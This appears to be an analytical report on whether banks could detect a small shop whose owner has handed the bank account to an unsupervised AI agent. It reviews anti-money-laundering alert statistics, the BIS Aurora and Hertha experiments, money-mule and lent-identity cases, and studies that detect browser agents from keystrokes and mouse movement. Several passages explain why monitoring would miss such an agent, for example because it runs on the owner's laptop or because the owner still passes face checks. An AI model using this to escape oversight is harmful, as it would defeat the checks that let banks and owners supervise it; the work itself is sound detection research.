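Large banks typically have three levels of analysts. The first removes obvious false alarms, the second looks for real grounds for concern, and the third investigates in depth and can recommend a suspicious activity report (SAR). Banks often fill the first two levels with recent graduates in cheaper countries. A former investigator told Redhead that first-level work was like "drinking from a fire hose" and that managers focused on volume.

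Suppose the agent finds a cheaper supplier of pans in a country that the bank rates as high-risk, and a $4,000 payment triggers an alert. The first-level analyst can look at the customer file and search the internet. The supplier is a real company that makes pans, and the shop sells pans, so the analyst would probably close the case. The alert would then never reach the second-level analysts, who can ask customers for information. Questioning the owner is the step most likely to reveal the agent, but the bank would skip it because the payment made sense.

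Besides closing a case or reporting it, an analyst can send the customer to the team responsible for due diligence. This suits a handover better, because there may be no crime to report but the bank's information about the customer is out of date. A bank could tell its analysts to do this whenever owners cannot explain their own payments.

Without such an instruction, an unexplained payment might lead to a SAR instead. John Court, general counsel of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, told a House subcommittee that the rules encourage over-reporting (*Testimony of John Court*, 2026). His example was the duty to report transactions with "no business or apparent lawful purpose". If the shop's agent paid $6,000 to a new company and the owner didn't know why, the bank might well file a SAR. The authorities would then have a report of suspected crime about an owner who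 had only been inattentive.

Court also supports a proposed Treasury rule that would let banks give less priority to lower-risk activity. That may be a sensible way to fight crime, but the shop is a low-risk customer, and if it triggered fewer alerts, there would be less chance of somebody asking who runs it.

### How many alerts are wrong

Drawing on consultancies' published estimates and the interviews, Redhead put the false alarm share at about 70–95% and found that 2–10% of alerts led to a report. Interviewees most often quoted a false alarm share of 80–90%. Two compliance professionals had seen 20–30% of alerts lead to reports. A survey by the accounting firm EY, which Redhead cites, found that the rate also varied by type of business, with 14% of alerts leading to reports in retail banking, 5% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets.

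Other sources give similar numbers, but they are not all independent. *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (Murphy, Robu and Steinert, 2020), an article from the consultancy McKinsey, puts the share of false alarms above 90% at most banks. Redhead's range is partly based on that article.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* gives a firmer count, though an old one. It surveyed 19 US banks, each with at least about $50 billion in assets, which said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs. That is about one report for every 25 alerts, or 4%, which fits Redhead's range. The ratio is rough because one report can draw on several alerts and some reports start with staff rather than an alert. The institute also has an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful.

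A newer survey by the institute measured effort instead of accuracy. Banks said each report took an average of 21.41 hours, while FinCEN had estimated 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs in the year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. These figures cover reports, not alerts, so they don't show whether the share of false alarms has fallen since 2017.

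Poor management explains some of the false alarms. One technology specialist told Redhead about regularly visiting medium-sized firms that had never changed the system's default settings. But Redhead thinks the main cause is the task itself, because banks mostly search for patterns of crime and seldom find out whether they were right. No customer rings up to complain when a bank misses money laundering, as they would with fraud.

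A handover to an agent has the same problem, since an owner who is happy with the agent has no reason to call the bank. Redhead argues that spotting a departure from a customer's known behaviour is easier than recognising a crime. That should help banks detect an agent that changes how the business operates, but not one that carries on as before.

Alerts raised by bank staff lead to reports much more often than the software's alerts do. Redhead's interviewees estimated the share at 50–60% for front-office staff, because staff check whether a suspicion makes sense before they raise it. Someone who spoke to the shop's owner might notice that the owner no longer knew the suppliers' names, but staff have few chances to talk to the owner of an online shop with an online bank account.

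### Do the reports start investigations or support them?

Redhead concluded that fewer than 10% of reports were of immediate use to law enforcement. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the figure at about 10% in 2017, and former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 RUSI study guessed 1–2%. The Bank Policy Institute found that, among surveyed banks that kept records, a median of 4% of SARs drew follow-up questions from law enforcement. None of these figures includes every report that proved useful later, when someone found it in a database.

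US tax investigators report far higher figures. The Internal Revenue Service's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) reports that the agency's criminal investigation arm searched BSA filings in 94% of its cases. Of the investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025, 88.6% had at least one filing about the main subject and 79.7% had a SAR, but only 11.7% began with a filing.

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats that last percentage as evidence that the system doesn't work. Anthony describes it as the share of investigations that began with a SAR, but it counts investigations that began with any kind of filing under the Act, including reports of large cash transactions. SARs started 89.3% of those cases, or about 10.4% of all investigations.

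Anthony's count of 275 investigations is an estimate. The IRS had not yet published its total for 2025, so Anthony averaged earlier years to get 2,631. Multiplying that by 11.7% gives about 308, while 10.4% gives about 275, so the 275 seems to cover only cases that began with a SAR. The 28.7 million reports include 21.5 million that banks and other firms had to file because a customer moved more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A fairer comparison would use only the 4.8 million SARs, which gives roughly one investigation for every 17,500 SARs, though this still leaves out investigations by every other agency.

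The high and low percentages can both be right because they refer to different stages of a case. Suppose a former bookkeeper tells the IRS that a restaurant owner is hiding income. An investigator opens a case, searches the database and finds two SARs about the owner from three years earlier. The case counts towards the 94%, the 88.6% and the 79.7%, but not towards the 11.7%, because it began with the bookkeeper's tip.

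The 11.7% seems inconsistent with a remark by Guy Ficco, the head of the investigators, whom the IRS quoted as saying that such data is "often the first signal that something isn't right". Anthony also sees a conflict with a FinCEN survey in which 86% of users said the data had helped to open a new investigation or examination. That conflict is weaker than it looks, because a user who had opened just one case this way in a year could say yes. About 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that a low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

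Anthony argues that if reports mainly help after a crime has come to light, investigators should get a warrant for the bank records instead. That would protect privacy, but investigators need to know which bank to approach, and an earlier report can identify it. The usefulness of the reports varies with the crime. Filings were linked to 47.6% of the FBI's active investigations in its organised drug crime programme and to 15.1% of its active international terrorism investigations.

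Cash reports seem to be the least used. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had viewed, through FinCEN's portal, only about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023.

A suspicious activity report (SAR) about the kitchenware shop would most likely sit in the database until an investigator looked up the owner's name for another reason. A bookkeeper might report hidden income to the IRS, but no agency opens cases about owners who have stopped supervising their software.

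### The cases that monitoring misses

All these figures are based on alerts or reports, but sensitivity also depends on the cases a system misses. To measure it, a bank would have to investigate a random sample of accounts that had never triggered an alert. That would be expensive, and an analyst who found nothing might have failed to recognise the crime.

Banks do a narrower version of this when they adjust their systems. They test a slightly lower threshold, and analysts judge whether the extra alerts would be worth having. This can show that a $10,000 limit should have been $8,000, but it cannot reveal a pattern for which the bank has no rule.

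Murphy and colleagues report rare data on missed cases, though for customer risk ratings rather than payments. Experts at a large North American bank reviewed a model's risk ratings of its retail customers. For every 100 customers the model had rated high-risk, the experts removed 72 and added 57 that it had missed. The model had therefore found only 28 of the 85 customers the experts considered high-risk, about a third. The data come from a single bank, and the ratings were checked only against the experts' judgement.

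The same article repeats an estimate that the authorities intercept less than 1% of laundered money. This estimate does not show how well banks' monitoring works, because a bank can report a payment that the police never recover.

For handovers, a bank could not even begin the calculation, because it has no list of accounts that agents run without supervision.

### Aurora and Hertha

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown cases by creating artificial customers, planting crimes among their payments and counting how many each method finds. The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has run two large experiments of this kind.

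The first was the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023). Its artificial data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The team planted money-laundering schemes that moved funds through many accounts, and compared fixed rules with four machine-learning models. It ran each method on data from a single institution, a whole country and all the countries together.

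With a single institution's data, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and the machine-learning models found more than twice as many. A model that analysed the network of payments between accounts across all the countries did best, finding about 80%. Compared with rules at a single institution, most of the supervised models produced about 40% fewer false positives with that institution's data and about 75% fewer with a whole country's.

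Real banks would probably gain less. Aurora's data had no missing fields, every institution recorded payments in the same format, and the criminals never changed their methods. No scheme lasted more than 14 days. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page, last updated in July 2025, says real-world tests are essential and announces a second phase to carry them out.

The second experiment was *Project Hertha*, a joint project of the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England. It tested what the operator of a payment system, who can follow money from one bank to another, could add to the banks' own monitoring. The artificial data contained 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million payments over a year. The team planted 2,000 criminal schemes of ten types, which involved about 1% of the accounts. It trained the supervised models on seven of the types, using the first nine months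 of data, and tested them on the last three months. The team left the other three types out of the training to represent new kinds of crime.

Each method could flag 1% of accounts. The table shows the share of illicit accounts that it found.

| Method | Known types of crime | New types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |
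| Payment system, unsupervised model | 8% | 5% | 6% |

With the payment system's scores, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts overall and 26% more of those in new types of scheme. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall gain material but small. Its models could also be set to flag fewer accounts with more certainty. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong, but when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flags were wrong.

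Neither experiment included a handover, and Hertha left out business accounts, so it would not have covered the shop. Pooling data also helps least in cases like the shop's handover, which involves one account and payments to its usual suppliers. In Hertha, pooling worked best on schemes spread across many accounts at different banks, and the payment system did much worse on schemes with few accounts.

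### A model with no handovers to learn from

The last row of Hertha's table matters most for handovers. The supervised model found 39% of the illicit accounts and the unsupervised model found 6%, because a model trained without examples of past crimes flags any rare pattern as suspicious. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts the unsupervised model flagged were legitimate.

To train a supervised model to detect handovers, a bank would need accounts labelled "handed over" and "still under human control". Its existing labels come mainly from past alerts and reports, and they are imperfect even for crime. A SAR records a suspicion that nobody may have confirmed, and an account without an alert counts as clean even though nobody has checked it. For handovers, the labels can be misleading. If analysts investigated 50 shops run by agents, found no crime and closed every case as a false positive,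 training on those cases would teach the model to give such shops a low score, which would help it find launderers but make it worse at detecting handovers.

Hertha's supervised model found 31% of the accounts in schemes of a type it had never seen. Those schemes were still money laundering, and they shared warning signs, such as large cash deposits, with the schemes in the training data. An honest shop run by an agent may show none of these signs, so this result is not evidence that the model could detect one.

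An unsupervised model needs no labels, but it can only detect unusual activity. At some of the banks in Redhead's study, alerts about cash fell steeply during the pandemic and cases of "unusual" digital activity rose, because millions of ordinary customers had changed their habits at once. The same could happen if many small businesses adopted agents, whether or not their owners were still in charge.

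The BIS Innovation Hub lists several ways to obtain labels for financial crime, but most of them are poorly suited to labelling handovers. Past bank reports and police intelligence contain handovers only by accident. Artificial data would depend on assumptions about how agents spend money, which the release of a new AI model could make out of date. Outside organisations are more promising, since a company that provides agents may know which accounts they can use, though it may not know whether the owners still check the results.

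A bank could also create the labels itself in a trial. It could recruit shop owners, ask half of them to hand their accounts to an agent on a known date, and ask the other half to use the same agent but review every payment carefully before approving it. Without the second group, a model might learn only to detect the software. Even with it, the owners would know they were being watched and might behave differently than usual.

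## Accounts lent or rented to other people

Banks have long experience with verified customers who let another person operate their accounts. The documents are genuine and the named customer can answer the phone, but the other person decides what happens. Banks have no set of known handovers to AI agents to learn from, and these similar cases involve people, so they can only suggest what would happen if an agent operated the account.

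Three forms are well known. Criminals move money through the bank accounts of money mules, who sometimes don't realise it. Some delivery riders rent out their verified accounts on apps such as Deliveroo, often to people who have no right to work. Some remote workers take jobs under another person's name, sometimes with that person's help.

### How common it is

Cifas, a UK fraud prevention service, runs a national database in which its members, including banks and retailers, record cases. According to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), members recorded more than 106,000 cases in 2025 in which the genuine holder misused an account or product, 43% more than in 2024. That category includes many kinds of misuse besides lending. Members also recorded more than 22,000 cases under a new heading for money mules. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports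 over 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% on a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) attributes part of the rise to better detection and the new heading. All these figures include only detected cases.

The only official figure for delivery accounts is a rough one. The UK government's *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working* says identity and right-to-work checks have led to "thousands" of riders being removed from the platforms, but that abuse continues. The BBC's *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers* cites a newspaper's finding that riders were renting out their accounts for as little as £40 a week.

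The best-documented cases involve North Korean remote workers, whom sanctions bar from US jobs. A single scheme run from Arizona used 68 stolen identities to defraud 309 US businesses, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. When the identity is stolen, the named person doesn't know about the job and has no control to hand over. Cases in which the named person took part come closest to a handover.

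### A verified employee who did none of the work

On 28 March 2023, Minh Vong, who worked at a nail salon in Maryland, showed his driving licence and US passport to the chief executive of a Virginia technology company on a video call. The company hired him as a developer and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. A man in Shenyang, China, then did the work with Vong's login. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, at least 13 companies employed Vong in this way between 2021 and 2024 and paid him more than $970,000 in total.

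The Virginia job lasted about four months. *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that it ended when the company applied for a security clearance for Vong and learned that he might have a second job. The chief executive fired him, and only then showed his picture to the senior developer who had first interviewed "Vong". The developer said that this was not the man from the interview or the daily meetings. The chief executive had seen the real Vong on a single video call, while the developer knew only the impostor, and until then neither had any reason to check that they had met the same man.

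The passport check had worked, in the sense that it correctly identified Vong. It could not establish who would be typing the following week.

Three other Americans lent their identities on similar terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes how they let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names and get through employers' video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The workers also opened bank accounts in the three men's names to receive the pay. Those accounts were formally held by real people with clean documents, one of them a serving soldier.

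### What exposed them, and when

Some employers found the substitution through their own monitoring. Amazon noticed that keystrokes from a new IT worker's laptop took more than 110 milliseconds to reach its systems in Seattle, rather than the tens of milliseconds expected from a worker in the US, according to HR Grapevine (2025). eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* reports that Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said the company found the worker only because it was looking for North Koreans. KnowBe4, a security company, interviewed one recruit four times by video and ran a background check, but the recruit was using a stolen identity. Its security team later detected suspicious activity linked to the new employee, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024).

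Outsiders uncovered other cases. Vong's employer learned of his second job through a government clearance check. A newspaper investigation drew attention to the trade in delivery accounts and led ministers to summon the platforms. Matthew Knoot kept employers' laptops at his home in Nashville so that an overseas worker could use them remotely, until the FBI searched the home in August 2023. Police in Romania, France and the UK broke up a group that had recruited hundreds of money mules to launder at least €3 million from an email fraud, according to Eurojust (2025).

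Knoot's scheme lasted about 13 months. Another, run by Erick Prince, lasted from June 2020 to August 2024 and involved more than 64 companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* covers both cases. These are the durations of whole schemes, and any one employer may have been fooled for only a few months. UK Finance's *Mule risk moving inwards*, an article from the banks' trade body, says banks take an average of eight months to intercept mules in existing accounts. It also estimates that checks at the application stage miss 75% of would-be mules. Both are industry figures and probably rough. There appears to be no official figure for how long a rented delivery account lasts.

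Court records may overstate the importance of police work, because an employer that notices an impostor in the first week can close the login and tell nobody, and no trial follows. The announcement about Knoot also doesn't explain what led the FBI to investigate him, which could have been an employer's own alert. We therefore can't tell from these cases what share of lent accounts monitoring catches, but they do show that someone can work behind another person's real, properly checked identity for a long time.

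### How well banks detect mules

Money mules are the only form for which banks have published detection rates. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a machine-learning model that scores customers on about 280 measures, including how incoming money compares with outgoing money, sudden bursts of activity and links to customers the bank has already reported. In the model's first month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, against 61% for the old rules. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to about 269.

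The 11% false alarm share is far below the 80–90% that Redhead's interviewees reported for money-laundering alerts in general. This is partly because the system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and analysts look at only about 100 of them. The analysts' confirmations are also not fully independent, because they first read an AI-written summary of the reasons for suspicion, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may influence their decisions.

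In tests, the model also caught 82% of the mules among cases that analysts had reviewed. That figure excludes mules nobody had reviewed, so it doesn't measure the system's sensitivity across all customers.

Although the method counts as monitoring, much of the model's information comes from outside the bank. It was trained on customers whose money the police had seized, along with mule cases that analysts had confirmed, and one of its inputs is the number of police orders a customer has received. The bank gets this police information after a victim reports a fraud and the police trace the money.

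A larger study from India, *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026), used five years of retail banking records covering 94,063 usable accounts, of which 2.6% were confirmed mules. Its model follows links between accounts that pay the same people or share an address or postcode. On accounts not used in training, it found 337 of 373 mules and wrongly flagged 68 of 13,737 other accounts, a false positive rate of 0.5%. The best-scoring conventional model, which used the same payment history without the links, found 222 mules.

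Links were less useful among the 100 most suspicious accounts, where one conventional model was right 99 times and the model that used links was right 92 times. They help find mules who look ordinary on their own, so a team that can review only a hundred cases would gain nothing from using links.

The test let the model use an account's history up to one day before investigators finished with it, so it shows that the model can recognise a mule by the end of an investigation, but not how many weeks earlier it could have done so. Mules were also fairly common in the data. If only one account in 1,000 were a mule and the model did equally well, about 85% of its flags would be wrong. The training data also label every undetected mule as a normal customer, as Ahmad and Deodhar point out.

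Neither study has much information on who gets flagged by mistake. OCBC's model gives older customers higher scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because older customers are vulnerable to recruiters. In the UK, 57% of recorded mule cases in early 2026 involved people under 30. A bank that used a model from another country could easily suspect the wrong age group.

### The same signals at the kitchenware shop

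The signals that expose lent accounts depend on a second human who has a location, uses a device and usually gets paid. The table shows how these signals apply to the kitchenware shop after month seven, when the agent works in the browser on the owner's laptop.

| Signal | What it can reveal about a lent account | What the bank sees at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| New device or location | Somebody else is logging in | The owner's laptop at the usual address |
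| Delayed keystrokes | The operator is far away | No extra delay, because the clicks come from the laptop |
| Money passing straight through | The account is a channel for someone else's funds | Takings still pay for stock, postage and advertising |
| Sudden burst after a quiet spell | A criminal has started to use the account | About 300 payments a month, as before |
| Many accounts sharing a device, address or payee | One group is running them all | One shop, one laptop and the usual suppliers |
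| A face that does not match | The verified person is absent | The owner, who passes |
| Changed typing pattern | Different hands are on the keyboard | Possibly a change, if the bank records typing |

Only the last row looks promising. The bank can't see where the agent runs, because its instructions arrive through the owner's browser and home connection even if the AI model is in a distant data centre. Amazon could also inspect its own laptop, while the bank sees only what the shop's browser sends.

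The pass-through signal is the strongest for detecting mules but the least useful here. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, RUSI, 2025) analysed £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. About 28% of the money received left within 15 minutes and another 25% within the hour. A shop that pays its pan supplier on the 30th of each month does not show this pattern.

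Account age doesn't help much either. About 60% of the mule accounts were more than a year old and about 20% were more than five, so many of them had a long, ordinary history before they were misused. Westmore and Owen note that such a history makes odd activity harder to spot, especially when the sums are small enough to be plausible for the customer. The shop's six months of human trading would give the agent a similar history.

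Some of these signals would reappear if the agent ran on a rented server or changed the business, and they would have the same innocent explanations as before.

### Where lending goes when controls tighten

Some people who depend on lent accounts respond to controls by using institutions with weaker ones. Three digital firms received 38% of the money that left the Lloyds mule accounts by instant bank transfer. Westmore and Owen also cite the UK payments regulator's finding that smaller payment firms handled just over 8% of such transfers in 2023 but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. Their interviewees thought that some newer firms had put growth ahead of customer checks.

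Launderers can also respond by switching from bank transfers to cards or cash. In the Lloyds data, nearly a fifth of the money left the mule accounts through debit cards and a tenth as cash. Experts told Westmore and Owen that card use was growing as banks tightened control of transfers, and that they expected it to grow further. The Lloyds data cover eight weeks at one bank, so they can't confirm a trend, and some of the card spending was on food and taxis, which may be mules spending their share.

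The verified person can also appear when called, as Vong did for his passport check. Delivery platforms have tried to make this harder by checking more often. Deliveroo and Just Eat both said they would move to daily face checks, according to Biometric Update's *UK delivery apps increase face verification checks as widespread account sharing alleged*. A rider who has rented out an account for £40 a week may not want to be available every day. But the shop's owner could complete a face check by phone each morning and otherwise ignore the shop. The check would confirm that the right person was present, but it wouldn't show what that person had decided.

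If banks began to question owners about agents, owners who were committing no crime might respond in some of these ways. An owner tired of phone calls about night-time payments might move to a bank that didn't call, or tell the agent to work only during office hours.

However, anyone who adapts by using a human front has to find one, pay them and trust them not to talk. The payments vary widely. One of the three men who lent their identities received at least $51,397, about 27% of the wages earned in his name, while another received at least $3,450, about 0.5%. Knoot received $15,100 from a scheme that earned more than $250,000. Even if the fee is small, each helper has evidence at home and could testify.

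Large schemes also leave shared traces. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that served more than 100 companies over about three years, with at least five helpers keeping hundreds of company computers in their homes. Each employer could see only one laptop at a plausible address, but anyone able to compare the employers' records would have seen many laptops at the same house. The Indian model uses such shared traces within one bank, and the Hertha experiment found them across banks.

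AI agents used in large numbers might be visible in this way. If one company ran agents for 5,000 shops from its own servers, the bank would see thousands of accounts with similar connections and perhaps similar habits. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, recommends checking whether a device has run an agent before and whether it has links to fraud elsewhere. These shared traces would identify the provider, but they would appear for all 5,000 shops, including those whose owners approve every payment. Agents running on each owner's own laptop would leave fewer shared traces. An honest owner also has no human front to pay, so the costs that limit criminals would not limit the shop.

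### Criminal money and lawful trade

Mule detection looks for criminal money. It works as well as it does because fraud victims complain and the proceeds have to move on quickly. If the kitchenware shop's agent trades lawfully, customers get their pans, suppliers get paid and the profit stays with the owner, so the police will never send the bank a seizure order that could serve as a training label. A bank could run OCBC's model on the shop and correctly conclude that the owner was not a mule.

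Delivery accounts are a closer match, because the work is lawful even though the person doing it may not be allowed to work. The delivery looks much the same whoever makes it. The Caterer explains that self-employed riders in the UK may legally ask somebody else to do their deliveries, so a change of rider doesn't by itself break the rules. Platforms therefore began to register substitutes and check their right to work, to separate permitted delegation from the rest. Banks face a similar difficulty, because an owner may lawfully use an agent and only some owners stop supervising it.

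Searching for people who use someone else's account can also cast suspicion on legitimate users. Under their agreement with the UK government, the platforms receive the locations of hotels that house asylum seekers. The University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’*, by researchers who have interviewed migrant riders, criticises the plan to match rider accounts against those sites and suspend suspected sharers. A rider who is entitled to work might often wait near such a hotel because it is beside a busy restaurant. Location is only indirect evidence of who is working and will sometimes be misleading, as the timing of night-time payments would be if used to judge who runs a shop.

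A direct question from the bank might work on the shop's owner, who is more likely to answer honestly than a mule or Vong. A mule who knows what the account is for has a reason to lie about it, and Vong had 13 salaries to protect, so the same question would be useless with either of them.

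## Detecting agents from typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Only a change in typing looked like a promising sign of a lent account in the kitchenware shop's case. The owner types an amount one key at a time and moves the mouse around the page, while software can fill the same box instantly. Between May and July 2026, three research teams tested whether websites can use such differences to recognise AI agents, and their best detectors made almost no mistakes. The results are good evidence that a website can detect software at work, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a handover, because an agent may leave the same traces whether or not its owner is watching.

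### From keystrokes to features

When the owner opens the bank's payment page, the bank can include a small JavaScript program that runs in the owner's browser. The program records each key press, key release, pointer movement, scroll and paste, along with its time in milliseconds. It then sends these records, called session signals, to the bank.

Raw lists of events are hard to compare, so the bank turns them into features, which are numbers that summarise a session. Suppose the owner presses the "4" key at 0 ms, releases it at 95 ms and presses "0" at 215 ms. The first key was down for 95 ms, and the gap before the next one was 120 ms. Over a whole session, the bank can calculate the average gap, how much the gaps vary, how far each scroll goes and how sharply the mouse's path curves. A feature can also record that an event is missing, for example that a supplier's name appeared in a box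 without any key presses.

A classifier trained on labelled sessions learns combinations of features that separate agents from humans, such as short gaps between keystrokes together with no mouse movement before a click.

### Precision, recall and F1

Studies of classifiers mostly report three measures, including recall and precision. Recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of real cases that a method flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 100% minus the false alarm share.

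In the earlier example of 10,000 business accounts, the method's recall was 80% and its precision was 80 correct alerts out of 575, or 14%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This method has an F1 score of 0.24. F1 reaches 1 only when precision and recall are both perfect, and a low value of either pulls it down. The method's accuracy, the share of all accounts classified correctly, is much higher, at about 95%, mainly because it does not flag most of the human-controlled accounts.

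Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who had used a chatbot to answer a survey. One of their tests flagged anyone who often switched browser tabs. It classified 79.9% of respondents correctly, but its F1 was only 0.545. A test that flagged nobody would have classified 77% correctly, because only 46 of the 199 respondents showed stronger signs of chatbot use, such as pasted answers.

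When a classifier has more than two groups to choose from, researchers usually average the F1 scores for each group. A classifier that confuses two agents with each other therefore gets a lower score, even if it never mistakes a person for an agent.

### Seven agents and 56 students

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, adding keyboards to a shopping basket and replying to a forum discussion. Each visitor had a separate copy of the site at its own address, so the team knew who had produced every session. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, spread across the tasks. Five were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus), and two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source programs. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers,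 producing 546 sessions.

The team gave its classifier 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size, time zone and fonts, and 50 features of behaviour. The classifier had to assign each session to one of the seven agents or to the students. Its F1 score was about 0.82 with browser features alone. With behaviour alone it was 0.9994, consistent with a single error in the roughly 1,500 test sessions. With both, it made no errors.

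Browser features did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude shared the same traits when they ran on the same Mac. The shop's bank would have a worse version of this problem, because the agent works in the browser on the owner's laptop and so has the owner's screen, fonts and time zone. No student in the experiment shared a set of traits with an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn that this was because the students used their own machines.

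Typing separated the groups most clearly. The table gives the averages for everyone who pressed keys to enter text.

| Who typed | Gap between keys | Time each key stayed down |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

The students' average gap was more than 12 times that of the slowest agent. Their gaps also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 ms, compared with less than 1 ms for each of the four agents. Students often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

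Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet aren't in the table because they pasted their text. Claude normally filled a box directly, without typing or pasting. It used separate keystrokes only in the forum task, where every agent was instructed to type.

Mouse movement also distinguished the agents from the students. Students moved the pointer across the page in a continuous curve, while agents jumped straight to the button and clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Some went directly to the target item, which suggests that they were reading the page's code, and others moved down in steps, as if looking at one screenful at a time. Scrolling was a less reliable sign than typing, since ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer on average than the students did.

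A real bank would find it harder to detect agents this way. The most useful feature in the classifier that combined both sets was whether the visitor had pasted anything. Students who were inventing passenger details had little to paste, but a shop owner with a supplier's invoice open in another window may well copy the account number from it. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7% of responses involved at least one copy or paste, including responses from people who showed no other sign of using a chatbot. Someone using dictation or other assistive technology might also fill a box without pressing a key.

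The students were a small, narrow group. Each supplied about ten sessions, and the team set aside 20% of all sessions for testing, so most students in the test had probably also supplied training data. A bank has to judge customers it has no training data for, some of them much older and slower at typing. The test also included only about 110 human sessions, too few to rule out a false positive rate of a few percent.

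The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, F1 from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. Adding browser features raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but some of that recovery may have come from recognising the researchers' test machines, which a bank couldn't rely on. The scores also don't show which kinds of errors the classifier made. It may mostly have mistaken one agent for another, which wouldn't matter to a bank that only wanted to know whether it was dealing with software.

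Short sessions may also limit detection. The behaviour-only classifier kept improving for about three minutes of activity, and the combined one for about a minute. An agent that logs in, pays one invoice and logs out could finish sooner than that.

### One agent in seven

Wang and colleagues also tested a commercial detector, Cloudflare's controls for blocking AI bots. Many websites use Cloudflare to filter their traffic. The team turned the controls on and sent all seven agents back to the site. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks.

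That result understates how well commercial detection can work. The team used Cloudflare's free plan, whose AI controls are aimed mainly at programs that collect web pages in bulk. Manus was also listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. The FP-Agent classifier, by contrast, had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of the seven agents on the same website. A bank that pays for a specialist product might do much better than one in seven, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

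### When a detector has no category for agents

Many existing detectors classify visitors as either people or bots, meaning older programs that follow a script. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Technical University of Munich, examined how such detectors classify AI agents. The researchers trained four types of model on human and bot sessions, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser.

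Three of the four models misclassified a large share of the agent sessions as human. The error rate was 39.1% for a simple neural network, 34.5% for a more elaborate one, and 30.0% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The fourth model, XGBoost, which is also built from decision trees, misclassified none. Choudhary and colleagues regard that as partly luck, because it relied on features, such as missing scroll events, that were not specific to agents.

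The team then added a third category for agents and retrained the models. In 30 runs, with three types of model each tested on ten random divisions of the data, the models never missed an agent or mislabelled anything else as one.

Choudhary and colleagues blame the original errors on the two-category design, but the new models were also trained on agent sessions, which the old ones were not. They acknowledge that a two-category detector would catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots, although it could not distinguish them from other bots. A bank that only wants to detect software may therefore need agent sessions in its training data more than a separate category for agents.

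The study's most useful finding for handovers is that the detector needed only two features, how often the mouse produced movement events and how much the length of clicks varied. The team had expected agents to show a rhythm of pauses and bursts, as the AI model worked out each step and then carried it out. It designed four features to capture this rhythm, then removed features one at a time to see which ones mattered. With all four rhythm features removed, the detector still caught every agent.

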